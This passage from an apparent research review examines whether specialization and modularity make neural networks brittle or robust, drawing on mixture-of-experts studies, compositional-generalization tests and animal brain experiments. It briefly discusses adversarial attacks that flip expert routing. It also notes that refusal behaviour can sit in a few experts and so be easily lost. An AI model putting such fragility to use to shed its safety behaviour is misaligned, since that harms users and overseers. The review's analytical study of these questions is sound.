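Sun and colleagues also tested their theory on the internal activity of T5-small, a small language model. They grouped its neurons by how similarly they respond and how useful they are for the task, then trained one simple classifier on each group and a router to choose one or more of these classifiers for each text. For comparison, they trained three standard linear classifiers that could use all the neurons. They trained everything on clean activity and added Gaussian noise for the test. The router also received the noisy activity, so this test includes routing mistakes, unlike their simulations with perfect routing.

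At the strongest noise, the routed classifiers lost less accuracy on three of four tasks:

| Task | Loss with routing (points) | Loss with the three standard classifiers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a film review is positive | 8.60 | 10.55 to 12.27 |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 7.67 | 10.25 to 12.39 |
| Judging how two sentences are logically related | 7.98 | 9.31 to 11.61 |
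| Sorting news by topic (AG News) | 7.75 | 3.92 to 5.98 |

The exception, AG News, is hard to interpret because a more detailed table in the paper's appendix conflicts with it. In that table, the routed classifiers lose about 26 or 27 points at the same noise level, compared with 32 for one of the standard classifiers. This reverses the order, and the losses are several times larger. The paper doesn't explain the conflict, which also casts some doubt on the other three rows.

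Both tables report only the drop in accuracy, without the accuracy on clean activity. The routed classifiers may have lost less accuracy only because they started with less, which is the floor effect that Leavitt and Morcos described.

The same problem of interpretation affects one of the tests on altered text. Swapping two neighbouring words lowered the score of one of the standard classifiers on the grammar task by 18.6 points, and lowered the scores of the routed classifiers by between 7.0 and 12.6 points. But a swap can make a grammatical sentence ungrammatical, so the right answer may change. A classifier whose answer stays the same could simply be less sensitive to grammar.

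In another experiment, the routed and dense versions are better matched because they share the same weights. Sun and colleagues divided neurons in a larger model, T5-base, into 96 groups and ran only some of the groups for each input. On film reviews with swapped words or typing errors, the version that ran 40 groups lost less accuracy than the full model and was more accurate on the altered text. This supports the theory's explanation that switching off irrelevant neurons keeps out their noise. The evidence is limited to one easy task with one or two small errors per sentence, but it doesn't have the problems with image size and training that make the vision result hard to interpret.

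### Attacks that change the routing

An adversary might do more damage to a routed model than random noise does. A tiny change to an input can push it across the boundary between two experts, and the output then jumps if the experts disagree. Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, analysed this risk for a smooth version of routing, in which every expert contributes in proportion to its router weight. They bounded how fast the output can change as the input changes. One part of the bound comes from the experts' own sensitivity and the other from the router. For two experts with equal router weights, the router's part is

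¼ |*f*₁(*x*) − *f*₂(*x*)| · |*s*₁ − *s*₂|

where *f*₁(*x*) and *f*₂(*x*) are the experts' outputs and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the vectors that the router uses to score them. If the experts agree at the boundary, this part is zero. If they give very different answers, it can be large. This is a precise version of the brittleness claim, but it applies only to inputs near a boundary. When the router strongly prefers one expert, a small change hardly affects the weights.

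Specialization can also reduce sensitivity. Puigcerver and colleagues proved that, with linear experts and fixed routing, a routed model can be less sensitive than a dense one by a factor of up to √*E*, where *E* is the number of experts, so four experts could halve the sensitivity. The best case requires each expert's inputs to be at right angles to the other experts' inputs, much like the separate blocks in the regression model.

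They also give an example in which the dense model is less sensitive. Two experts receive exactly opposite inputs that need the same answer. The dense linear model is insensitive only because it can't fit both sets of inputs and always answers zero, which is wrong.

The experiments used a vision transformer with 32 experts in every other layer, where two experts process each image patch. It misclassified 17.8% of clean ImageNet images, compared with 19.3% for a dense model with the same basic design. The mixture-of-experts model also had lower error over a wide range of attack strengths. However, it needed about 40% more computation per image, 12.4 billion operations instead of 8.9 billion.

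A larger dense model, trained to match the routed model's accuracy, used 17.9 billion operations and was about as robust to attack. This comparison is more relevant to the brittleness claim. At equal accuracy, routing seems to have made little difference to adversarial robustness, though the routed model needed less computation.

By the researchers' measure, the standard attack changed up to about a fifth of the routing decisions in one early layer, and a stronger attack changed about half. Since the routed model still kept its advantage, Puigcerver and colleagues infer that experts on either side of a routing boundary produce similar outputs. They also found that all models with more than two experts were about equally robust after fine-tuning on ImageNet, which is another sign of redundancy.

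These models may therefore have been robust partly because their experts weren't very specialized. Puigcerver and colleagues recognize the tension, since experts that all learn the same thing waste capacity. Their results don't show how robust a model with many narrow experts would be, such as the language models Herbst and colleagues studied. The attacks also followed the network's gradient, which doesn't capture the jump that occurs when the router switches experts. An attack that searches for these jumps might do more damage.

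### Forcing the wrong experts

In the two-block regression example, specialists lost their advantage once the router randomly sent about 14% of examples to the wrong specialist. Teng, Li and Wen (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, studied how much wrong routing harms a real language model. For each token, they replaced the experts the router ranked highest with experts from the middle of its ranking.

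The model's average error per token rose from 3.187 to 7.249. If the error is in the usual units (nats), this is like going from choosing among 24 equally likely tokens to choosing among about 1,400, so the experts were far from interchangeable. Routing attacks did much less damage in the vision experiments, but this test was also harsher. It misrouted every token, and it used experts from the middle of the ranking, whereas an uncertain router would more often pick the next-best expert.

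Teng and colleagues argue that part of the problem is poor training. Training the router to use all experts equally doesn't guarantee that each one handles its tokens well. Their method tries to strengthen the weaker experts without changing how the router selects them:

1. Compute the model's prediction error on each token as usual.
2. Charge each expert that processed the token with part of this error, in proportion to its router weight and the size of its output.
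3. Keep a running average of each expert's charges, and give more weight to experts with a high average.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted total.

The method raised the average score on seven sets of questions from 54.0% to 55.2% for a model with 746 million parameters, and from 66.3% to 67.7% for one with 10.3 billion. Forced misrouting raised the error from 3.182 to 7.071, an increase 4.3% smaller than with ordinary training.

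Specialization increased at the same time. The researchers sorted test questions into six domains and found that the amount of information the choice of expert gives about the domain rose by 12.9%. The experts' average performance advantage on their preferred domains rose by 30.2%, although the share of an expert's work that came from its main domain rose by only 1%.

Specialization increased while the damage from wrong routing fell, so more specialization doesn't always make wrong routing more harmful, at least for small changes of this kind. But the damage fell by only 4.3%, and the researchers report no repeated training runs, so some of the difference could be chance.

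It's also unclear whether the method works for the stated reason. In step 3, an expert's new weight is proportional to exp(μ + ηℓ), where μ is its old weight, ℓ is its average charge, and η sets how strongly the charge counts. The smaller model did best with η at 0.001. A rough calculation, which is not from the paper, suggests that at this setting an expert whose average charge is higher by 1 gets a weight only about 0.1% larger, and that charges would have to differ by about 100 for the weights to differ by 10%.

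Two of their other results fit the suspicion that the expert weights do little. The smaller model kept almost three-quarters of its gain when η was ten times smaller. About three-quarters of the gain disappeared when the researchers left the size of the experts' outputs out of the charges. The method may therefore work mainly by focusing training on tokens to which the experts respond strongly. Whatever the cause, the model became slightly more specialized and slightly more tolerant of wrong routing.

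That tolerance didn't make the model better on unfamiliar text. On 60,000 examples from sources that weren't in the training data, the average error was 3.157 with the new method and 3.151 with ordinary training. The gap between the best and worst experts shrank by 7%. These results are a reason to test models on unfamiliar inputs separately from forced misrouting.

An average error can also hide the loss of one important function. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* that safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, can be concentrated in a few experts, which makes it easier to lose.

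### Using more experts when the router is unsure

Another way to limit the damage from wrong routing is to rely on more experts when the choice is uncertain, as the best possible predictor did in the two-block example. *Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure* (Saliencro, Desai and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models. Its experts are small sets of added weights, trained while the original model stays unchanged.

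The usual rule runs the four highest-ranked of 16 experts for every token. The adaptive rule adds experts in order of rank until the combined probability the router gives them reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, the model runs one expert if the router gives its first choice a probability of 0.85, but four if the top four get 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10. The rule can add up to two more when the chosen experts' outputs disagree. The researchers set the threshold so that the average is still four experts per token.

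On ordinary test questions about general knowledge, science, mathematics and code, accuracy was 52.8% when the model always used four experts and 53.7% with the adaptive rule. On a shifted set of questions, accuracy fell by 2.5 points to 50.3% with four experts, but by only 0.6 points to 53.1% with the adaptive rule. Choosing the number of experts at random, with the same average, lowered accuracy on ordinary questions to 52.1%, so the benefit there depends on adding experts for the right tokens.

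The result on shifted questions is harder to trust. Saliencro and colleagues describe these questions only as harder, more ambiguous and "flatter", without naming them. If "flatter" refers to the router's probabilities, they tested the method on exactly the inputs for which it adds experts.

The comparison may not use equal computation either. The researchers say that they kept the average number of experts fixed, but also that the model used more experts because the shifted questions made the router less certain. If the threshold stayed the same, the average would rise above four. The extra experts could account for much of the gain, since running six experts instead of four for every token raised accuracy on ordinary questions by 2.1 points. A fair test would give the fixed rule as many experts as the adaptive rule used on the shifted questions.

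Even if the gain from running extra experts is real, it may be smaller in a full mixture-of-experts model. Here the experts only adjust the output of a complete dense model, so choosing the wrong expert spoils only part of the answer. In a model whose experts do most of the computation, running extra experts might help more because wrong choices do more damage, or it might add noise from experts that have nothing useful to contribute.

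The router's uncertainty could also help an overseer notice unfamiliar inputs. Saliencro and colleagues combined it with the disagreement between experts into a warning score. The score was higher for an unfamiliar question than for an ordinary one 66.8% of the time, compared with 64.0% for a standard score based on the model's confidence in its answer and 50% for guessing. It takes almost no computation, but it would miss many unfamiliar inputs or raise many false alarms.

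## Tests on new combinations of familiar parts

An input can be new to a model even if the model has seen every part of it before. Modularity should help most with this kind of distribution shift. SCAN, a test that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018, is a simple example. A network reads a command in a small artificial language and translates it into moves, so "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. In one version, the training commands include "jump" only by itself and "twice" only with other actions. The network then has to translate "jump twice".

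A network could do this with one part that looks up the move for an action and another that repeats whatever move it receives, and neither part would have to learn anything new. A network that had memorized whole commands would have no answer for this new one. Memorizing also takes many more examples, since 20 actions and 20 ways to modify them make 400 commands to memorize but only 40 things to learn separately.

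A part that repeats moves helps on these tests only if it can repeat any move. A network with one part for "walk twice" and another for "run twice" is specialized and modular, but still can't handle "jump twice".

### Networks that learn the same job twice

To find out whether ordinary networks reuse their parts, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, searched for the weights behind each function:

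1. Train a network on the whole task, then freeze its weights.
2. Give every weight a switch that either keeps the weight or removes it.
3. Train only the switches, on one part of the task, with a penalty for each weight they keep.
4. Treat the weights that remain as the module for that part. Then reverse all the switches to see what the rest of the network can do without it.

One network had to add or multiply two numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The operations shared fewer weights in the middle layers than near the input and output, so the network had partly specialized.

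Another network received four two-digit numbers and had to add the first two and the last two, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. It could have learned addition once and used the same weights for both sums. The table gives the accuracy of a recurrent network with some of its weights removed. Guessing would be right 1% of the time.

| Weights kept | First sum | Second sum |
|---|---|---|
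| Those needed for the first sum | 100% | 1% |
| All except those | 2% | 100% |
| Those needed for the second sum | 1% | 100% |
| All except those | 99% | 2% |

This is an almost perfect double dissociation, but the two modules do the same job. The network learned addition twice, each time from only half the examples. The result was similar when the network received one pair at a time and so did not need to compute both sums at once. An overseer would have to edit both copies, as with backup attention heads.

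Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard because a module needs its inputs in a consistent format wherever they come from. In an ordinary network, the weights that carry information also transform it, and training doesn't encourage separating these two functions.

Csordás and colleagues then looked for the same problem in SCAN. They first trained networks on a random sample of all kinds of commands, so the networks could already handle "jump twice". Next they trained the switches on the version in which "jump" appears only by itself. If the network had a general rule for "twice", the switches should have kept it, because other commands needed it. But the remaining weights did much worse on new commands with "jump", in both a recurrent network and a transformer. In the recurrent network, the switches had removed almost half of the last-layer weights for the JUMP output. They conclude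 that the networks used separate weights for particular combinations instead of general rules.

The SCAN result is weaker evidence than the double addition. The penalty pushes the switches to remove anything the training commands don't need, which could include the normal connection between "jump" and a general rule. Drori later found that pruning language models can produce circuits that the full model doesn't use, and the same may have happened here. In the addition experiment, the network could still do each sum after the other's weights were removed, so it must have had two working adders.

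### Giving each rule its own module

Modules might be more useful if each one matched a rule of the task. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested this on artificial tasks with two to 32 rules. In the simplest kind, the network receives two numbers and a label that identifies the rule, and each rule adds the numbers with different weights. Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models of four designs. One was monolithic, with no separate modules. The other three had as many modules as rules and differed in how they chose among them. An ordinary modular network chose using both the numbers and the label, a restricted version used only the label, and a perfectly specialized version was built to use the correct module for each rule.

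The perfectly specialized network did best in 61.4% of the experiments, followed by the restricted version with 20.5%, the monolithic network with 10.8% and the ordinary modular network with 7.3%. The ordinary modular network did better than the monolithic one in 59.6% of cases when only those two were compared. So modular design alone brought only a small advantage, and most of the potential gain depended on assigning the right module to each rule.

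Perfect specialization also helped on inputs outside the training distribution, especially when there were many rules. This counts against the idea that specialization makes networks brittle in general. But the researchers tested larger input values and sequences of other lengths, not new combinations of rules.

To find out what went wrong in the ordinary modular networks, Mittal and colleagues measured module collapse, the underuse of some modules that Sun and Guyon describe. One of their scores is

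*C* = 1 − *R* × min *p*(*m*)

where *R* is the number of modules and *p*(*m*) is the share of the work that module *m* does. Suppose there are four equally common rules. Modules 1 and 2 handle one rule each, module 4 handles two, and module 3 is never active. The smallest share is zero, so *C* is 1, the worst possible score.

They measured specialization separately, because a network that uses all its modules equally for every rule has no collapse but no specialization either. One measure is

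*S* = 1 − *I*(*m*; *r*) / log *R*

where *I*(*m*; *r*) is the mutual information between module and rule, or how much knowing one reveals about the other. *S* is 0 when each rule has its own module and 1 when the choice of module has nothing to do with the rule. In the four-rule example it is 0.25, because knowing the rule always identifies the module but knowing the module doesn't always identify the rule.

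Both scores got worse as the number of rules grew, which is also when specialization was most valuable. The networks received new examples at every training step, so a shortage of data can't explain this. The modular networks could also represent the perfectly specialized solution. The restricted version specialized slightly better than the ordinary network, so part of the problem was that the numbers interfered with the ordinary network's use of the label. But the restricted version also collapsed, even though the label identified exactly which rule to use. Mittal and colleagues conclude that training a network only to reduce its task error isn't enough, and they suggest adding other incentives, such as a penalty for using the modules unequally.

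### Pressures that make networks evolve modules

Biologists face a similar puzzle, because many biological networks are modular even though natural selection rewards performance rather than modularity. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon simulated evolution by randomly changing networks and keeping the networks that best met a goal. According to *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (2007), simulations with a constant goal usually produce networks that aren't modular. Even a network that starts out modular soon gains connections that improve its performance but make it less modular.

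Kashtan and Alon evolved modular networks by repeatedly switching between goals that combined the same subgoals in different ways. The networks evolved a module for each subgoal, and when the goal changed, evolution quickly rewired the connections between modules. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) later showed that modules also emerge in a model simple enough to solve mathematically, and used it to suggest why such changing goals can speed up evolution. But *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (2015) notes that modules appear only when the goal changes at certain rates, and that some types of network don't develop them.

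Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, found a selection pressure that produces modularity even when the goal stays the same. Their networks received eight pixels from a simple artificial retina and had to report whether certain patterns appeared on both the left and the right side. Selection favoured accuracy alone in some populations, while in others it also favoured fewer and shorter connections, a pressure similar to the penalty that Liu and colleagues later used in training.

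After 25,000 generations, the median modularity score *Q* was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. The left and right inputs were in separate modules in 56% of trials with the cost and in none without it. Median accuracy was also slightly higher with the cost, at 100% compared with 98%.

The researchers then took networks that had solved the task perfectly and changed the goal from reporting patterns on both sides to reporting a pattern on *either* side. This combines the same two subproblems in a new way. Networks with the connection cost needed a median of three generations to solve the new task, compared with 65 for those without it. When the goal changed from "either" to "both", they needed 12 generations compared with 222.5.

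Like the AI Safety Camp's argument, these results are about relearning, not about networks with fixed weights. Modularity may not be the only reason for the difference, because the networks that evolved with a connection cost also had fewer nodes and connections, so evolution had fewer parameters to adjust.

### How far scale goes without modules

If networks without built-in modules can learn to handle new combinations, developers may not need modular designs for this purpose. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, trained such networks on tasks that each combined a few components from a fixed set. The networks did better on new combinations when they were larger or had trained on more combinations. When each task used up to three of 16 components, *R*² on new combinations was between 0.95 and 1.00 (1 is a perfect prediction), depending on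 how the researchers described the task to the network.

One possible reason is that a general solution is simpler than memorization when there are many combinations. Redhardt and colleagues proved that a plain network can approximate tasks of this kind with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of components, while the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of components in each task. They did not prove that training will always find the general solution.

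The training examples also had to include every component, and no group of components could appear only in isolation from the rest. The version of SCAN in which "jump" appears only by itself seems to break the second condition, which may partly explain why it is so hard. Performance also fell when a few components were rare in training, but not when a few were especially common.

Adding more examples of the same combinations is much less useful. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image classifiers to recognize two properties of an object, such as its shape and colour. With up to four times as many images of the same combinations, accuracy still fell by 60–80% on new ones. It fell this much even though the researchers chose the version of each network that scored best on the test images, which should have overstated how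 well the networks would do in practice.

Training on more varied combinations did help. When training included more than three-quarters of the possible pairs, accuracy on the remaining pairs exceeded 90% for most of the datasets. The network's internal activity also became nearly additive, so its response to a blue circle was roughly the sum of a "blue" direction and a "circle" direction.

Additivity makes a network's responses to new combinations predictable. If a network has seen a red square, a red circle and a blue square, its response to a blue circle should be its response to the blue square, plus its response to the red circle, minus its response to the red square. Uselis and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, two combinations for each shape and each colour are enough for a simple classifier to get every other combination right. Large pretrained models such as CLIP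 and DINOv2 were only partly additive. Some recognized certain properties in new combinations more than 90% of the time, but did worse on other properties.

These results are encouraging for oversight, because the networks that handled new combinations best were also easier to read. Redhardt and colleagues trained linear probes to identify a task's components from a network's activity, and the probes worked best on these networks. They found a similar pattern in four image generators, which they prompted for pictures such as a panda with melons for eyes and a Hawaiian shirt. The probes' accuracy in identifying the requested elements accounted for 49% to 76% of the variation in success across prompt types.

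This is a correlation, and it concerns directions in a layer's activity rather than specialized neurons. A network can also be readable without being robust. When Uselis and colleagues trained networks on a moderate variety of combinations, probes could identify both properties perfectly, but the networks' accuracy on new combinations was only 60–80%. The probes had an advantage because their training included every combination.

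### When modular designs do better

Modular designs can still have an advantage when data is limited. Suppose ten examples are enough to learn a function of one number. Covering a function of six numbers equally densely would take a million examples. But if that function is a sum of six functions, each depending on one of the numbers, a network with one module for each may need only about 60.

Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024) derived a general version of this argument in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*. In their simplified model, the amount of data a monolithic network needs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. For a modular network, it can stay constant as long as the task is a sum of simple parts and each module receives only a few of the input dimensions.

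In practice, the modules have to find the right directions in the input. One experiment used a sum of waves, each varying along its own direction. An ordinary modular network needed more data than a monolithic one, because training didn't align its modules with the waves. Boopathy and colleagues therefore added a step before the main training to choose the directions that let the modules fit the data with the smallest weights. They reasoned that fitting the data along the wrong directions takes larger weights. With this step, the modular network needed less data than either of the others, and it did nearly as well as one that started with the true directions.

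They also tested the method on inputs made of several small photographs, each of which the network had to classify. Each module became sensitive to a single photograph before the main training began, and the trained network could classify combinations of classes it had never seen together. A modular network can still outperform a monolithic one when its modules are imperfectly aligned. On a variant of the wave task, the ordinary modular network had an error of 0.56, compared with 1.30 for the monolithic network and 0.39 for the new method.

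*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) also reports that, on tasks made by composing functions, modular networks did much better than the other designs on unfamiliar data, although all the designs did about equally well on familiar data. The modules had to be deep enough to compute their functions. When they were too shallow, the network's ordinary layers did part of the computation. In one of these experiments, the researchers used four modules for a task with four functions, so the number of modules already matched the task.

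This match between modules and the true parts of the task is a recurring condition in these studies, and modular wiring doesn't guarantee it. Clune and colleagues gave their networks a problem that needed information from the whole retina at once, so it had no separate parts for modules to match. The connection cost still made the networks more modular. In *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, Salatiello (2026) bases part of the case for modular designs on a theorem that no single learning method is best for every problem, and concludes that developers should build modules for specific problems. By the same reasoning, a division that suits one problem may be useless or harmful for another.

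Matching modules to the parts of a task is easiest in artificial tasks, because the researchers choose the parts. Redhardt and colleagues point out that the process behind real-world data is mostly unknown. A developer can give a network one module for each side of a retina, but nobody has a complete list of the parts of English text. A language model's experts might divide text in a way that works well on familiar material but poorly on new combinations. Labelling the experts won't show whether they do, so developers would need to leave some combinations out of training and test the model on them.

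## Recordings and silencing experiments in animal brains

Neuroscientists studied the division of labour in brains long before anyone studied it in language models, and the two fields use similar methods. Neuroscientists record neurons while an animal performs a task, and these recordings help to explain what a brain might gain from neurons that don't specialize. They also switch off groups of neurons to see what the animal can no longer do when part of its brain fails.

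### Neurons that respond to mixtures

Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that supports memory and decisions, are hard to label because their responses depend on several aspects of a task at once. This property is called mixed selectivity. To find out whether it is useful, one group of researchers analysed recordings of 237 prefrontal neurons from two monkeys.

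The monkeys saw two objects in turn and had to remember them and their order. In the recognition version of the task, they then judged whether a second sequence matched the first. In the recall version, they picked out the two objects from a set of three by looking at them in the right order. The first object was one of four and the second was one of the other three, so the two versions made 24 conditions. One neuron responded mostly to two of the objects, and only when they came second in the recall version after one particular first object.

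A smaller example, which isn't from the study, shows what such neurons can add. It has two objects, A and B, and three neurons.

| Condition | Neuron 1 (object A) | Neuron 2 (recall) | Neuron 3 (object A in recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, recall | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, recognition | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, recall | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, recognition | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose another neuron takes a weighted sum of these signals and responds if the total passes a threshold. It should respond to A in recall and to B in recognition, but not in the other two conditions. No choice of weights works with only neurons 1 and 2. The totals for the two conditions that need a response always add up to the same number as the totals for the other two, so the first pair can't both be above the threshold while the second pair are both below it. With neuron 3 included, weights of −1, −1 and 2 give totals of 0, −1, −1 and 0, and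 a threshold of −0.5 separates the two pairs. Four conditions allow 16 yes-or-no rules. The first two neurons can support 14 of them, and all three can support all 16.

Neuron 3 helps because it combines object and task nonlinearly. A neuron that only added the signals of the other two would not make any more rules possible. The patterns of the first two neurons lie in a plane, and neuron 3 moves one pattern out of that plane, raising the number of dimensions from two to three.

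With 24 conditions there are 2²⁴ rules, or about 16.8 million. The researchers estimated how many a simple classifier could carry out on new trials, and took the base-2 logarithm of that number as the dimensionality of the activity. To study larger populations, they created extra neurons by relabelling the objects in the real recordings. With enough neurons, dimensionality reached the maximum of 24 while the monkeys were remembering both objects. For simulated neurons that each responded to one aspect of the task, dimensionality stayed below 8, or fewer than 256 rules.

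Specialized neurons could also reach 24 dimensions if each responded to exactly one of the 24 conditions. The researchers ruled this out for the monkeys because too many neurons were active in each condition. Such a code would also need a new set of neurons whenever the task gained another aspect. Specialization therefore limits a simple readout when neurons specialize in single aspects, and requires more neurons when they specialize in combinations.

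Dimensionality fell when the monkeys made mistakes in the recall version, although both objects could still be decoded as accurately as on correct trials. The fall came from the nonlinear part of the mixing. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports a similar pattern in mice that had to combine two cues to choose which way to turn. In the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, neurons carried 86% less information about the combination of cues on error trials. These results are correlations, so the loss of mixing may have caused the mistakes, or something else, such as inattention, may have caused both.

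The results don't support the idea that mixing makes a brain sturdier. The researchers who studied the monkeys argue on theoretical grounds that neurons with strongly nonlinear mixing are more sensitive to irrelevant variation than specialized ones, and call this kind of mixing the most useful but also the most fragile. Its main advantage is that a new readout can learn almost any rule without changes to the neurons it reads. That advantage concerns learning rather than brittleness, as does the AI Safety Camp's argument for modules.

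Mixing makes neurons harder to label. In one test, the researchers added noise that made each neuron's average response the same in the recall and recognition versions of the task. A classifier using the whole population's activity could still distinguish the two versions. An overseer could have found this information with a probe, but not by labelling neurons one at a time.

*Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* describes some neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex that responded only to a number, its order or a decision, and others with mixed selectivity, which responded to combinations. Mixed selectivity also occurs in humans. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) recorded neurons in people playing a chase game and found some that responded to mixtures of the positions of the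 player, the prey and the predator.

### Codes that are both orderly and flexible

If each condition had its own random pattern of neural activity, a readout could learn any rule, but what it learned from some conditions would not generalize to the others. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) looked for codes that allow this generalization.

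The study's two monkeys saw one of four images on each trial and had to hold or release a button. For two of the images, a correct response brought a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct action for every image switched without warning. The monkeys got the first image after a switch wrong more often than chance, but they did better than chance on the other images the first time each appeared under the new rules. They had evidently learned that the correct actions for all the images switch together.

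The four images in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be split into two equal groups in 35 ways. One split separates the two contexts, another the rewarded conditions from the unrewarded ones, and most of the others mean nothing in particular. Bernardi and colleagues used two measures:

- Shattering dimensionality is a decoder's average accuracy over all 35 splits, where 0.5 is chance. A high value means that simple readouts can learn many different rules.
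- Cross-condition generalization is a decoder's accuracy on conditions left out of its training. For example, a decoder might learn to tell the two contexts apart on rewarded trials and then have to do so on unrewarded ones.

The two benefits can conflict, as in the three-neuron example. Suppose a decoder learns to tell A from B in recall only, with its boundary halfway between the two patterns. It will also be right in recognition if neuron 3 responds less strongly than neuron 1. If neuron 3 responds more strongly, the decoder gives it too much weight and mistakes A for B in recognition, where neuron 3 is silent. Any response from neuron 3 makes all 16 rules possible, but a weaker response needs a larger weight, which amplifies noise. A moderate amount of mixing therefore gives some of both benefits.

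The monkeys' brains seem to have had such a compromise. Before an image appeared, the representations of context and the previous trial's reward value generalized across conditions in all three recorded areas. Shattering dimensionality was also higher than it would have been if each variable had only its own direction in the neural activity.

| Measure | Hippocampus | Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | Anterior cingulate cortex |
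|---|---|---|---|
| Shattering dimensionality before the image | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Shattering dimensionality after the image | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Fall in generalization for context on error trials | 0.107 | 0.069 | 0.065 |
| Fall in ordinary decoding of context on error trials | 0.069 | 0.063 | 0.053 |

Bernardi and colleagues found that generalization fell significantly on trials where monkeys made mistakes, but their data do not show that ordinary decoding stayed the same. They emphasize that the fall in ordinary decoding was not significant. In the two cortical areas, though, it was almost the same size as the fall in generalization, and the estimates for ordinary decoding were about three times as noisy.

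Generalization does not depend on specialized neurons, because rotating a code, as in the animal example, does not change how well it generalizes. Bernardi and colleagues found few specialized neurons in their recordings, and the variables that generalized did not depend mainly on them.

They found a similar geometry in an artificial network trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. There are 35 ways to split the eight digits into two equal groups, and a decoder could learn nearly any of them from the network's last hidden layer, with an average accuracy of 0.96. Only the decoders for the two splits that the network had been trained on generalized to digits left out of the decoder's training. This is a warning for anyone who relies on probes, because a probe would have succeeded on nearly all of the other 33 splits, which the network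 had no reason to make.

Learning can produce the orderly part of the neural code. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, neurons that distinguished two contexts for one set of stimuli did not at first tend to do so for another set (a correlation of −0.15), but after learning they did (0.37). More dimensions aren't always better. When researchers disrupted signals from the cerebellum in *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation*, cortical activity gained dimensions but generalized less well.

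### Switching off one hemisphere

Recordings can't show what a brain would do without some of its neurons. To find out, researchers can make certain neurons in mice sensitive to light, so that a laser silences a small area for a fraction of a second.

Several such experiments used the anterior lateral motor cortex, a premotor area in both hemispheres that helps plan licking. A mouse feels with its whiskers whether a pole is nearer the front or the back, waits, and then licks left or right to report the answer. While it waits, activity in this area predicts which way it will lick.

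In early experiments, researchers silenced the area in one hemisphere during the wait. When the light went off, activity quickly returned to the pattern for the planned movement. The silencing affected the mouse's choice mainly when it came close to the response. When they silenced both hemispheres, the information about the choice didn't come back. When they cut the fibres between the hemispheres, each could hold the plan by itself, but a silenced hemisphere could no longer recover it from the other.

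Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, recorded from both hemispheres at once. In each hemisphere, about 42% of neurons of the main type distinguished left trials from right trials, and about half of these preferred each direction. Each hemisphere therefore held a copy of the whole choice rather than specializing in one direction.

After a brief silencing of one hemisphere, the difference in firing between left and right trials recovered to 2.24 spikes per second by the end of the 1.7-second wait, compared with 2.87 on ordinary trials. Mice chose correctly on 77.3% of trials with silencing and 83.9% of trials without it. Guessing would give 50%, so silencing removed about a fifth of their advantage over chance.

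Recovery varied greatly. In some sessions, each hemisphere kept its information about the choice while the other was silenced. In others, silencing the left hemisphere also erased the information in the right, which then recovered poorly. Chen and colleagues measured a hemisphere's modularity as the share of this information it kept while the other was silenced. This measure is closer to functional modularity than to the wiring score *Q*. When the undisturbed hemisphere was more modular, neural activity and the mouse's performance recovered better.

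They conclude that modularity is required for robustness, but their measure makes this partly true by definition. If silencing one hemisphere erases the plan from both, neither has anything left to restore it from. Their analysis of ordinary trials is more independent evidence. They predicted the strength of the choice signal in one hemisphere, *x*, from its own past and from the signal in the other hemisphere, *y*:

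*x*ₜ₊₁ = α*x*ₜ + β*y*ₜ

The weight β could take one value when *x* was strong and another when *x* was weak. The fitted values showed that the other hemisphere had less influence when *x* was strong. This would explain why silencing one hemisphere hardly affects the other, whose signal is still strong, and how the intact hemisphere can then restore the silenced one, whose signal is weak. The influence estimated from ordinary trials also predicted how well the brain recovered from silencing. In Stanford University's *Reliable short term memory depends on dynamic safety switches in brain networks*, Nuo Li, one of the researchers, compares this arrangement to an electricity grid.

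Chen and colleagues also trained artificial networks with two halves. The networks became robust without any silencing during training if their units were nonlinear and the connections between the halves started out weaker than those within each half and stayed fixed throughout. Wang, Abe and colleagues (2025) say it is still an open question how a brain gets such an arrangement.

### Spare copies and specialists

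The mice were protected because they had two copies of the plan and damage to one didn't spread to the other. To see why both conditions matter, suppose each hemisphere independently fails 10% of the time. If either copy is enough, the plan is lost only when both fail, or 1% of the time. If a failure in one hemisphere always spreads to the other, the plan is lost 19% of the time, compared with 10% for a single copy.

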